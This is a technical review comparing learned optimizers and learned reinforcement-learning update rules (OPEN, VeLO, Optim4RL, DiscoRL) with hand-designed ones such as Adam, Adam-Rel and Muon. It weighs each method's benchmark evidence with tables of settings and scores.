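Goldie and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate, its two decay rates and whether the learning rate should fall to zero during training. They ran each combination of settings on four seeds (eight for the gridworlds described below) and kept the combination with the highest final return. They don't give the number of combinations. Tuning every hand-designed optimizer on every task took about 16 GPU-days in total, while meta-training OPEN took 16 to 32 GPU-days per task.

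The chosen settings give some idea of how thorough the search was:

| Task | Learning rates searched | Chosen rate | Decay rate for m | Decay rate for v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Breakout | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Freeway | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Space Invaders | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Ant | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
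| Gridworlds | 0.00005 to 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This is more careful than the usual practice of running Adam at its defaults. However, the best rate was the highest allowed for Breakout and the lowest allowed for Freeway, so a wider search might have improved Adam in both games. PPO's own settings stayed fixed throughout.

### Held-out tasks

To test generalisation, Goldie and colleagues meta-trained OPEN on randomly generated gridworlds, small mazes with objects to collect or avoid, and tuned Adam on the same collection. They tested both on six kinds of gridworld outside that collection, with 64 runs each and agents from half to eight times the original width. OPEN beat Adam in every case. When they varied training length instead, Adam won only in a couple of gridworlds at the shortest length.

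OPEN also did significantly better than Adam over 32 runs when both were moved to Craftax-Classic without further tuning. But Adam did slightly better than OPEN when it was tuned directly on Craftax-Classic, with PPO settings also chosen for that game. Adam's best learning rate there was five times the one that suited the gridworlds and was again the highest in the range searched. OPEN therefore removes the need for a learning-rate search on the new task, which is useful if each run takes a lot of compute. A user with enough compute for the search seems to do at least as well with Adam.

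The 2025 comparison of search methods by Goldie and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It tested an OPEN optimizer from the 2024 study, meta-trained on the four MinAtar games, against a program that o3-mini had developed from Adam. OPEN performed well on the MinAtar games but had overfitted to them, and o3-mini's program did better on unfamiliar environments. That program was almost identical to Adam. It used OPEN's extra inputs only to give different layers different learning rates, and it became much worse when o3-mini later tried to use more of them. It also benefited from a learning rate tuned for Adam on each environment. The comparison therefore shows the value of a simple rule plus tuning, and gives little evidence that o3-mini improved on Adam.

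### VeLO and the limits of scale

OPEN's narrow meta-training might explain its overfitting, and the obvious remedy is to meta-train on a much larger and more varied set of tasks. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) had already tried this outside reinforcement learning, using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) to meta-train an optimizer on image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and many other networks. On the paper's own benchmark of 83 tasks, the optimizer trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and about half of them more than four times as fast.

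VeLO's meta-training included no reinforcement learning. When Metz and colleagues tried VeLO with PPO on Ant, the robot learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than with Adam at its default settings. In a second trial, they replaced PPO with evolution strategies, and the robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

Besides unfamiliarity, there are at least two more specific reasons. First, meta-training rewarded VeLO for reaching a low training loss, but *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Yan and colleagues, 2023) points out that in reinforcement learning a lower loss doesn't reliably mean a higher return. Second, VeLO always started from a randomly initialised network during meta-training. When Metz and colleagues had it take over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss immediately spiked. PPO creates a somewhat similar situation,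 because each new batch changes the objective for a partly trained network. The second explanation is inferred from VeLO's supervised tests, and nobody seems to have checked it directly.

Goldie and colleagues argue that adding reinforcement learning tasks to VeLO's training would not have been enough, because VeLO lacks inputs that describe the special difficulties of reinforcement learning. Their experiments give this some support. A version of OPEN without those inputs scored below Adam on the four MinAtar games combined, even though it was meta-trained on those games.

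Lan and colleagues had taken another approach with Optim4RL, which they meta-trained directly on reinforcement learning. When they recorded an agent's gradients in a gridworld, most were around 0.001 midway through training, and a large share were zero at the end. An optimizer that learns from one agent at a time therefore receives a constantly changing mix of gradients. To avoid this, they trained many agents at staggered stages, so that every update of the optimizer drew on early, middle and late training. Optim4RL keeps the form of Adam's update, but two small recurrent networks produce m and v in place of the running averages. Lan and colleagues report that an Optim4RL trained only on toy tasks could train agents on unseen Brax tasks. According to Goldie and colleagues, however, it failed to beat hand-designed optimizers consistently, both in Lan and colleagues' tests and in their own.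 In some of Goldie and colleagues' environments, it made no progress during meta-training. But their version was not a strong baseline, because they replaced the original meta-gradients with evolution strategies and set its learning rate to a tenth of Adam's, as tuning it would have taken too much compute.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on VeLO's value even in supervised learning. It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings on four large tasks from an independent benchmark. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task and was not consistently faster than the others. On the image-recognition task, its training loss was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam.

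Metz and colleagues presented VeLO as free of settings, but the user has to specify the number of training steps in advance. Rezk and colleagues found that VeLO's results depend heavily on this number. When they entered 75% of the available steps, VeLO reached the training target on one task and missed it on another, and when they entered 100%, the results were reversed. They tested only four tasks, but the baselines were untuned, which makes the result worse for VeLO. Faster training on new tasks was supposed to justify the compute used for meta-training, so these findings undermined the main argument for it.

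### The one-line alternative

Adam-Rel, the step-counter reset by Ellis and colleagues, keeps both running averages, so with every new batch Adam repeats the rescaling that it normally uses only at the start of training. If the gradient has jumped, the rescaling cancels the overshoot. If it hasn't, the rescaling shrinks the steps, by a factor of

√(1 − 0.999ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

at the nth step after the reset. This is 0.32 at the first step and about 0.15 from the tenth to the sixteenth.

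The second effect may matter more. Ellis and colleagues measured gradients during PPO training on Craftax-Classic and found that under Adam they grew by only about 29% after a new batch, far less than the extreme jump in their theory. They also tested Adam with equal decay rates for m and v, which also prevents the overshoot, but this did no better than standard Adam. Adam-Rel may therefore work partly as a learning-rate schedule that repeats with every batch.

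The measured gains are substantial for such a small change:

- On 55 Atari games with 10 runs each, PPO with Adam-Rel beat PPO with Adam in 33. In the weaker half of the results the two were similar. At the 75th percentile, Adam-Rel reached 338% of human performance and Adam 220%.
- On Craftax-Classic, over a billion steps and eight runs, it achieved a higher score and did better on the two hardest goals, collecting diamonds and eating a plant.
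- With DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that learns action values instead of a policy, it reached 65.7% of human performance on a 10-game Atari benchmark, compared with 28.8% for Adam. Ellis and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer in this test, so smaller steps alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

Erasing Adam's running averages as well has had mixed results. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) did this whenever the objective changed in Rainbow, a descendant of DQN. They found that m matched the direction of the gradient reasonably well just before a change (0.39, where 1 is a perfect match) but not at all just after it (−0.002). Erasing the averages improved Rainbow's scores. Ellis and colleagues found the opposite with both DQN and PPO. When they repeated the experiment on the same games as Asadi and colleagues, their full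 reset roughly matched the published returns but scored lower than their own Adam baseline. The strength of that baseline may explain part of the disagreement.

Some of the problems these fixes address may begin outside the optimizer. In continuous-control tasks, PPO's policy usually draws each action from a bell curve whose width, σ, shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) proves under mild conditions that the gradients grow without limit as σ approaches zero. Growing gradients make Adam overshoot at its default decay rates. In the paper's experiments, existing remedies for plasticity loss worked largely by indirectly changing σ. If so, controlling σ directly could address some of the problems now left to the optimizer.

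Nobody seems to have compared OPEN directly with Adam-Rel, the one-line fix, but separate experiments give a rough idea of how much of OPEN's benefit Adam-Rel captures. One of the inputs to OPEN's network is how far PPO has got with the current batch, and removing it lowered OPEN's returns. Adam-Rel gives Adam similar information, but it has no counterpart to OPEN's dormancy input, whose removal hurt OPEN most.

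The settings in the table above also suggest that OPEN's gains on its training tasks come mostly from something other than avoiding Adam's overshoot. Under the formula of Ellis and colleagues, Adam's worst overshoot is about 6.6 times the intended step at the default decay rates and about 2.1 times at rates of 0.9 and 0.99. With both rates at 0.99 there is no overshoot. Tuning had therefore already removed most of the overshoot from every task except Asterix. OPEN's advantage over Adam in the four-game test was largest in Asterix, but the tuning runs there favoured the default rate of 0.999, so overshoot is a doubtful explanation for that game too.

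Adam-Rel, the manual fix, looks stronger than OPEN on unfamiliar tasks. On Craftax-Classic, Adam-Rel beat Adam, while OPEN did slightly worse than an Adam tuned for the game. Adam-Rel was tested over a billion steps and OPEN over 30 million, and OPEN was not tuned on the game. Still, someone with a working PPO program could try Adam-Rel in a minute, and the published evidence gives them more reason to expect an improvement from it than from OPEN.

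### Adam and Muon in 2026

Adam and AdamW remain the usual baselines in reinforcement learning, and their most prominent challenger, Muon, is also designed by hand. Adam scales each parameter's step separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the running average of their gradient so that all the main directions of change have about the same strength. In pretraining large language models, Muon has matched AdamW with roughly half the computation.

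Reinforcement learning suits Muon less well, because the weak directions in a noisy gradient may be mostly noise. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe mixed results from earlier work, including minor gains reported for NVIDIA's NeMo RL library and failures elsewhere. They ran their own comparison on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, using language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and three GRPO-family algorithms.

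With the smallest model and one of the algorithms, Muon raised the success rate late in training from 29% to 55%. But it was also taking steps about 3.5 times as large as AdamW's. When Ruan and colleagues scaled Muon's steps down to match, its advantage in final success disappeared. Tuning AdamW had a similar effect with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows success late in training and the average over the whole of training:

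| Optimizer and learning rate | Late success | Average over training |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 0.000001 | 0.945 | 0.792 |
| AdamW, 0.000003 | 0.940 | 0.853 |
| Muon, 0.00003 | 0.936 | 0.856 |

AdamW cannot always take larger steps, though. With the smallest model, it lost nearly all its success at learning rates of 0.000005 and above, whereas Muon stayed stable with large steps. This stability seems to be Muon's real benefit. It may explain the much larger gap on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Muon's late score was 0.854 and AdamW's was 0.197 at a learning rate carried over from ALFWorld.

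Muon hasn't fully replaced Adam even in programs that use it, because it applies only to weight matrices. Ruan and colleagues used AdamW for the remaining parameters. They also list about ten recent variants of Muon and alternatives to it, all of them designed by hand rather than meta-trained networks like OPEN or VeLO.

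## How DiscoRL learns a whole update rule

LPO and OPEN both keep PPO's way of estimating advantages. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a 2020 method, drops it. A recurrent network reads 20 steps of an agent's experience backward and, for each step, outputs a number that replaces the advantage and a target for a 30-entry prediction with no predefined meaning. DeepMind researchers meta-trained this network on 15 toy tasks, most of them grid worlds with objects to collect, and then used it unchanged to train agents on Atari games, which are much harder. The agents beat human scores in 14 games, and transfer improved as the researchers added toy tasks. But according to *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, LPG beat A2C in only a few games and trailed it overall. People also still had to choose settings such as the learning rate for each new environment, as they do for hand-designed algorithms.

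DiscoRL builds on LPG's design and comes from an overlapping team at Google DeepMind. On the project page, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe it as a neural network that defines the loss function in place of handwritten equations. Its agents predict far more than LPG's did, and its meta-training uses complex games. The team meta-trained two rules, Disco57 on 57 Atari games and Disco103 on those games plus two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30.

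### What the agent predicts

A PPO agent for an Atari game with 18 possible actions needs 19 outputs: 18 action probabilities and one value. A DiscoRL agent needs 22,560. The sizes below come from asystemoffields, in *disco-torch*, an independent PyTorch version of Disco103:

| Output | Meaning | Size for A actions | Size for 18 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π(s) | The policy | A | 18 |
| y(s) | Not fixed in advance | 600 | 600 |
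| z(s, a) | Not fixed in advance, one vector per action | 600 × A | 10,800 |
| q(s, a) | The action's value, as probabilities over 601 possible levels | 601 × A | 10,818 |
| p(s, a) | The policy the agent expects to have one step after taking the action | A × A | 324 |

Like the two classic value functions, the vector y depends only on the state, while z depends on both the state and the action. DiscoRL treats each vector as a probability distribution over 600 categories. The categories have no predefined meaning, and each acquires one only if the search finds a use for it.

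Such a use is hard to find through search because y and z don't directly affect what the agent does. They matter only once the rule has learned both what to put in them and how to use them to update the policy. LPG's meta-training tended to become unstable without several added penalties, while a version with an ordinary value function trained stably.

### From experience to targets

The rule itself is called the meta-network. Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025), the code published with the paper, includes Disco103's trained weights, so outsiders can examine its structure. According to *disco-torch*, whose outputs match the original's to within about a millionth, it has 754,778 parameters. It works as follows:

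1. The agent acts for about 30 steps, and the program records its outputs, the rewards and any episode endings.
2. Small networks condense the record of each step into 27 numbers. They reduce a whole 600-entry prediction to a single number.
3. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, goes through the steps from last to first. When it reaches a given step, its memory therefore summarises what happened afterwards.
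4. A slower recurrent network receives averages over whole batches and keeps its memory throughout the agent's training. It rescales the LSTM's output, so the rule can act differently early and late in training.
5. For every step, the final layers produce a target for the policy, π̂, and targets for the two free predictions, ŷ and ẑ.

The layers that output ŷ and ẑ contain about 41% of all the parameters. The rule thus gives the agent very detailed prediction targets but receives only a narrow summary of the result.

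### The loss

The agent changes its parameters to bring its outputs closer to the targets. It measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match:

D(p̂, p) = Σ p̂ᵢ · log(p̂ᵢ / pᵢ)

The loss is the average, over the batch, of

D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + D(q̂, q) + D(p̂, p)

The meta-network produces the targets in the first three terms. The targets in the other two come from handwritten formulas. q̂ is a conventional estimate of the action's value, and p̂ is the agent's actual policy at the next step.

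Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the target probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.19. A network normally computes probabilities from raw scores, and the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the current probability minus the target, π − π̂, which is −0.3 for the first action and +0.3 for the second. Gradient descent therefore raises the first score and lowers the second, each in proportion to the gap between the current probability and the target.

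An ordinary policy-gradient step fits into this form. For an action a with advantage A, it changes the scores in proportion to A·(1ₐ − π), where 1ₐ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. The target

π̂ = π + A·(1ₐ − π)

produces the same change, provided that A is small enough for π̂ to remain a valid set of probabilities. If A = 0.2 in the example and the agent took the first action, the target is 0.6 and 0.4. Setting π̂ equal to π turns the push off, as PPO's clipping does for a sample that has already moved far enough. The meta-network can also choose targets that correspond to no known formula.

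### The meta-gradient

DiscoRL improves the meta-network with the chain rule given earlier for meta-gradients. If φ stands for the network's parameters and θ₂₀ for an agent's parameters after 20 updates, the direction of improvement is approximately the average, over all agents and environments, of

(dJ/dθ₂₀) · (dθ₂₀/dφ)

Each agent in a large population makes 20 updates with the current rule. The updated agent then plays again, and the advantage actor-critic method (A2C) uses this new experience to estimate dJ/dθ₂₀, the change in parameters that would raise the agent's return. Backpropagation carries the estimate through the 20 updates to the meta-network. The extra play takes a noticeable share of the experience. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) re-ran the procedure on a small scale and used 43 million of 225 million steps for this play.

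The population for Disco57 had 128 agents. Each trained for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it, so the rule always had to work for both new and well-trained agents.

In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) reduced the memory use that limits meta-gradients to a few updates. All five researchers also worked on DiscoRL. A meta-gradient is the gradient of a calculation that itself contains gradients. Standard programs work backward through both levels and store a lot of data along the way. They rearranged the calculation so that one level runs forward, which gives the same answer. In a representative setting, this cut the memory in active use by up to 95% and running time by 25%.

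Twenty updates are still a very small part of an agent's lifetime. In Gaspard's version, each batch contained 280 new steps, so at one update per batch, the longest lifetime of a million steps would include about 3,600 updates. A 20-update window would cover around 0.6% of them. DiscoRL is therefore susceptible to the short-sightedness that Jackson and colleagues found in LPG. Its slower recurrent network gives the rule information about training so far, but meta-training still credits the rule only for improvements that appear within the window.

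### Why targets instead of a loss

In many earlier attempts, the meta-network produced a loss, a single number for the agent to minimise. The DiscoRL paper argues that producing targets is strictly more expressive, because it also covers methods such as Q-learning and temporal-difference (TD) learning, the method most critics use.

A two-state example shows why a loss can't reproduce them. An agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and receives a reward r. TD learning moves its estimate for state 1 toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for state 2, which it leaves alone:

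change in V₁ ∝ r + γV₂ − V₁

change in V₂ = 0

If these changes came from the gradient of some loss, the effect of V₂ on the first line would have to equal the effect of V₁ on the second, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The first effect is γ and the second is 0, so no such loss exists. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) generalizes this result to linear value functions.

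TD learning treats the later value estimate, V₂, as a fixed target and updates only the earlier one, V₁. Minimising the squared error (r + γV₂ − V₁)² over both estimates would change V₂ as well. If r = 0, V₁ = 0 and V₂ = 10, it would raise V₁ but also lower V₂, so a poor estimate for the earlier state would make a good estimate for the later state worse. DiscoRL's agents also treat all the meta-network's outputs as fixed targets, so the search can consider rules of this kind from the start.

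This advantage in expressiveness holds only over a plain loss that doesn't block gradients. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* pointed out in 2020 that a learned loss can also represent TD learning if the program blocks the gradient through the later estimate. The paper preferred targets instead because an update toward a target seemed less likely to make the agent's parameters diverge.

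Even so, an update rule that doesn't follow the gradient of a loss lacks the usual assurance that each small step lowers that loss. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) notes that TD learning with function approximation can diverge or oscillate even when the data has no noise. A learned rule carries the same risk, and no theory bounds it. LPG's researchers could only check convergence by experiment, and found that predictions from different random starting points converged to almost the same values in a set of grid worlds.

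### Where the rule can be used

The meta-network receives the agent's outputs but not its observations, so it can be used whether the agent's input is an image or a list of numbers, and regardless of the size of the agent's network. The number of actions can also change, because the meta-network applies the same weights to every action, with the average over all actions as context.

Gaspard's experiment used this flexibility. The agents in its meta-training received 33 numbers and had four actions. The finished rule then ran without modification on tasks with between 3 and 18 actions, including Atari games in which the agent reads 128 bytes of the console's memory. This shows that the rule's inputs and outputs were compatible with the new tasks, but not how well it performed on them.

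DiscoRL handles only discrete actions, because four of its five outputs need a list of actions. It can't control Brax's robots, which use continuous forces, unless someone divides the forces into steps or redesigns the rule. PPO handles both discrete and continuous actions.

Language models choose each token from a very long list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, z would contain 30 million numbers for every token the model writes, and p would contain 2.5 billion. Someone could shrink or drop these outputs, but Disco103 takes them as inputs, so the change would probably require new meta-training.

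### What people still designed

DiscoRL learns more of the algorithm than LPO or OPEN, but "whole update rule" needs some qualification. People supplied at least the following:

- **The value function.** The agent learns q from Retrace, a hand-designed formula for using experience from an older policy. Retrace gives less weight to later rewards if the current policy would probably have acted differently. According to *disco-torch*, advantages are among the meta-network's inputs, so the conventional quantity that LPG did without is back.
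- **The agent's optimizer.** Agents use Adam, with a limit on how far any parameter can move in one step. The limit equals the learning rate, so it also removes the overshoot that Ellis and colleagues found in PPO.
- **The signal for meta-training.** A2C estimates which changes would help the agents, so a hand-designed reinforcement learning algorithm guides the search for a better one.
- **The stabilisers.** A slowly changing copy of the agent, 90% old and 10% new at each update, steadies the calculations. Each agent's meta-gradient goes through its own Adam before averaging, which keeps games with large gradients from dominating. Penalties discourage abrupt policy targets and predictions that settle too early.

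In notes on the paper, the blogger davidlxu (2026) adds the agent's architecture and the KL form of the update to the list. Some of these parts would be easy to replace. For example, a learned optimizer could replace Adam, although nobody seems to have tried this.

Lehman (2025), a machine learning researcher who wrote the commentary *Nature* published alongside the paper, considers the human-designed search space the main conceptual advance. It is broad enough to contain new algorithms and smooth enough to search. However, the search can't arrive at a radically different idea of reinforcement learning unless a person first enlarges the space. Lehman also doubts that the long series of small improvements meta-gradients provide will lead to open-ended invention.

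This objection limits what DiscoRL shows about automated research in general, but it matters less for the comparison with PPO, because a practitioner who wants a better algorithm doesn't need a new conception of the field. The ablations are more relevant to that comparison, since they indicate which parts the performance depends on.

### What happens without each part

The DeepMind team repeated the discovery process with parts removed and tested the resulting rules on Atari. The rule was much weaker when they removed either the value function q, which is a human concept, or the free predictions y and z, which are the machine's own.

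In LPG, a rule that learned what to predict outperformed one that had only a standard value function, which suggested that value functions might be limiting the search. DiscoRL uses both kinds of prediction and performs worse when either is removed. Value functions may therefore be useful but incomplete, and LPG's comparison may have missed this because it tested the two kinds separately rather than together.

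In a third variation, the team meta-trained a rule on grid worlds instead of Atari games, and it did much worse on Atari than the standard rule. They concluded that strong rules have to come from complex environments. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of complexity, because the standard rule was meta-trained on the test games and the grid-world rule was not. Testing both rules on games that were new to them would separate the two explanations. Familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because Disco57 also did well on unfamiliar benchmarks.

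Meta-training in simple environments can still improve a rule. Gaspard meta-trained a rule on 16 small games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The rule outperformed its untrained starting point in all 26 games tested, although it usually performed worse than DQN. Gaspard suggests that the training games' short episodes and frequent rewards gave the rule little training in long-term planning.

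### What the learned predictions encode

LPG's predictions resembled value functions. A small network trained on the 30-entry prediction vectors could recover true values for several discount factors at once, including ones the agent hadn't used. An ordinary value estimate, which is a single number, contained too little information for this.

DiscoRL's predictions seem to capture different information from LPG's. Oh and colleagues found that they identify events a moderate time ahead, especially large rewards and changes in the policy's future entropy. According to notes by davidlxu, the predictions often spike just before such events and depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and value function do. One plausible reason is that DiscoRL's agents already have q, so learning the same information again would add little.

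These findings are correlations, and a prediction could contain information about future rewards that the rule never uses. A further experiment tested this by altering the agent's future predictions. The agent's current targets changed considerably, so the rule had learned to bootstrap, or base one estimate on a later one, as TD learning does.

"Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online" (2020) had already shown in a simpler setting that a search can find this idea. Its learned rule received only three steps of play at a time from Catch, a game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a pellet falling down a grid. Looking only three steps ahead is not enough to play perfectly, but the agent learned to catch every pellet, so the rule must have used predictions about what lay beyond those steps.

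The predictions may not keep their meaning on tasks unlike those that produced them. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train agents to cooperate with a partner that was also learning. They report that one of the 600-entry predictions stayed close to maximum entropy, which would mean that it encoded very little. Their figure of 8.485 nats is hard to interpret, because the entropy of a single distribution over 600 categories can't exceed about 6.4 nats. They also found that this nearly uninformative output still helped by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a few actions. If so, part of Disco103's benefit on unfamiliar tasks may come from a general pressure to keep exploring, rather than from predicting future events as it does on Atari.

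## How DiscoRL scored in its authors' tests and in others'

The DeepMind team tested both rules by keeping the rule's weights fixed and using it to train new agents from scratch. On the project page, Oh and colleagues call the tests on unfamiliar benchmarks "zero-shot". The term describes only the rule, because the agents still need a normal amount of training on each task. The two rules had met different benchmarks during meta-training:

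| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 console games | Seen; scored 13.86 | Seen; about the same |
| ProcGen, 16 games with randomly generated levels | Held out; beat all published methods | Seen; higher |
| DMLab-30, 30 first-person 3D tasks | Held out | Seen; higher than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a 2D survival game | Held out; competitive | Held out; human level |
| NetHack, a text-based dungeon game | Held out; third on a 2021 competition leaderboard | Held out; higher |
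| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Held out | Held out; close to the best published result |

According to the *Nature* paper, the team trained two agents per environment on Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The resulting 114 Atari runs are enough for a fairly steady average across all the games, but two per game are too few to rank two algorithms on a single game. On the held-out benchmarks, the team did some tuning of the agents by trying three learning rates, but did not tune the rule. Most of the baseline scores came from earlier publications. For NetHack, the team also trained IMPALA, an older DeepMind actor-critic algorithm, under the same settings as Disco57.

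### Atari, where the rules had seen the games

The Atari score is an interquartile mean (IQM) of the runs' results, scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 1. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Disco57's 13.86 means that, on average over that middle half, its agents beat random play by almost 14 times as much as a human does. Dropping the highest quarter keeps a few games with enormous scores from dominating, but because the lowest quarter is dropped too, a rule could fail badly on a dozen difficult games without lowering its score much.

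No hand-designed rule had a higher published score, and davidlxu calls this the paper's strongest claim. The previous leader, MuZero, learns a model of the game and searches through possible futures before each move. Disco57's agents don't search this way, and the paper reports that they needed much less running time.

The result shows that meta-training can produce a rule that beats hand-designed ones on the games used to train it. It is weaker evidence that the rule is a better general algorithm. Researchers also developed PPO and its rivals with Atari in mind, so no algorithm in the comparison was entirely new to these games. But a rule like Disco103 has about 750,000 weights that meta-training can fit to the games, far more than the handful of settings a person adjusts.

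Published baselines are hard to compare with DiscoRL because the size of the agent's network, the amount of experience and the treatment of the screen images can all differ between publications, and each affects the score. Training the same large network with PPO on the same amount of experience would show how much of DiscoRL's lead comes from its update rule.

### Held-out benchmarks

ProcGen gives the best evidence that Disco57 generalises. The benchmark's levels change between episodes, so an agent can't succeed by memorising them, and Disco57's training included none of its games. Disco57 beat published methods there, including PPO and MuZero. ProcGen still has a lot in common with Atari, since in both an agent plays arcade-style games from images with a small set of actions.

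NetHack differs more from the training games. Disco57 came third on the leaderboard of a NeurIPS 2021 NetHack competition without hand-written subtasks or specially shaped rewards. The leaderboard doesn't control for computing power or network size, so the comparison with IMPALA is more informative. IMPALA did much worse with the same settings, which suggests that the rule itself was responsible for a good part of the result. A PPO run with those settings would also have been useful.

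Disco103 improved on Disco57 on all three benchmarks left out of both rules' training. It reached human-level performance on Crafter and came close to MuZero's performance on Sokoban, a puzzle that rewards planning ahead. Oh et al. conclude that rules get better as the number and variety of training environments grow. The comparison is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the search for Disco103 also used more agents and computation. Each rule also came from a single search, so chance could explain part of the difference.

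The public release includes Disco103's weights but not Disco57's. Disco103's meta-training included ProcGen, so outsiders would have to repeat Disco57's meta-training to test the claim that a rule learned on Atari transfers to ProcGen. They can test Disco103 on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, or on tasks of their own, and so far they have mostly chosen small tasks.

The simplest of these is Catch, the paddle-and-pellet game. An agent trained with *disco-torch*, the PyTorch version, catches 18% of the pellets after 250 updates, 95% after 350 and all of them after 400. The original code gives the same final result. This confirms that the released rule works, but Catch is far too easy to be useful for distinguishing a strong algorithm from a weak one.

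### Gaspard's tests on six small tasks

Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN in November 2026, as part of the GREMLIN experiment on meta-training with randomly generated games. Each agent trained for 4 million steps on one of six familiar tasks. In Acrobot it swings up a two-jointed pendulum, in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft, and the other four are Atari games. The table gives the average final return of five agents, plus or minus the standard deviation between them:

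| Task | Disco103 | DQN | GREMLIN's rule | Same rule before meta-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 ± 3 | **−82 ± 3** | −227 ± 153 | −499 ± 1 |
| LunarLander | 94 ± 25 | **188 ± 74** | 47 ± 23 | −185 ± 11 |
| Breakout | 1.6 ± 0.5 | **9.2 ± 1.1** | 3.5 ± 2.8 | 1.4 ± 0.1 |
| Space Invaders | 220 ± 57 | **297 ± 46** | 178 ± 139 | 150 ± 6 |
| Qbert | **874 ± 467** | 409 ± 116 | 282 ± 133 | 161 ± 10 |
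| Seaquest | **441 ± 94** | 389 ± 185 | 189 ± 26 | 75 ± 3 |

Disco103 trailed DQN, an algorithm from the mid-2010s, on four of six tasks. Disco103's lead over DQN on Seaquest is small compared with the spread between agents. On Breakout, a game used in its meta-training, Disco103 did barely better than an update rule with random weights.

These results don't contradict the *Nature* paper, because the agents differed in their networks, inputs and amount of training. Gaspard's agents had small networks with layers of 64 units and read the 128 bytes of the console's memory. The DeepMind team's agents had large convolutional networks, which suit images, and saw four frames of the screen. The DeepMind team's agents trained for 200 million steps, while Gaspard's made 4 million decisions, or about 16 million frames of play. His agents therefore had between 2% and 8% as much experience, depending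 on whether a step means a decision or a frame. Some of them were still improving when training ended. Disco103's average on Qbert rose from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 at the end.

The learning rate is another reason for caution. Gaspard used 0.01 for Disco103 on all six tasks, which is the rate in *disco-torch*'s Catch example and may be too high for Atari. The rate for DQN was 0.0003. The final tests also used DQN's highest-valued action every time, but sampled Disco103's actions at random from its agents' policies. The experiment still shows that, at these settings, Disco103 is an unreliable replacement for DQN for someone who wants to train a small agent quickly. Gaspard did not include PPO among the baselines.

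GREMLIN's main purpose was to test whether meta-training needs games designed by people. Each of its games is a random neural network that takes a state of 32 numbers and one of four actions, and returns the next state. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches the output of a second random network, and the other half is a third random network's score for the new state. Every episode lasts 128 steps.

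Many such games would be pointless, so Gaspard screened each one by training two agents on it with a variant of DQN. A game passed if both agents beat the best constant action and the best repeating pattern of actions. He meta-trained on 16 of the first 48 games that passed. On four of the remaining games, the resulting rule scored 96% of the way from random play to DQN. On the human-designed tasks, it fell much further behind DQN and trailed Disco103 on five of the six. The screening may favour DQN, since a variant of DQN had to be able to learn every game. GREMLIN's results also came from a single meta-training run, so another run might do noticeably better or worse.

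### Disco103 against PPO on small problems

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, did compare Disco103 with PPO. This audit, from September 2026, tests how the rule copes with long training, rewards of different sizes, continuous experience, sudden changes and sparse rewards. Most of the tasks are variants of Catch or games from MinAtar. In the table, 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, except in the last row, which gives points per step:

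| Task | Disco103 | PPO | A2C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.928 |
| Catch, with the ends of episodes hidden from the agent | 0.997 | 0.738 | 0.001 | 0.932 |
| Catch on a 24 × 24 grid | 0.974 | 0.908 | 0.970 | 0.884 |
| Tracking, an endless task of following a moving target | 0.731 | 0.131 | −0.001 | 0.964 |
| MinAtar Breakout | 0.0875 | 0.0843 | 0.0847 | 0.0859 |

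Disco103 finished above PPO in every row, but PPO learned faster on ordinary Catch. It reached the study's target score after about 13,700 steps of play, compared with 22,300 for Disco103. A2C, an older and simpler method, did about as well as Disco103 on the larger grid. DQN's scores in the first three rows may understate what it had learned, because it kept taking 5% of its actions at random.

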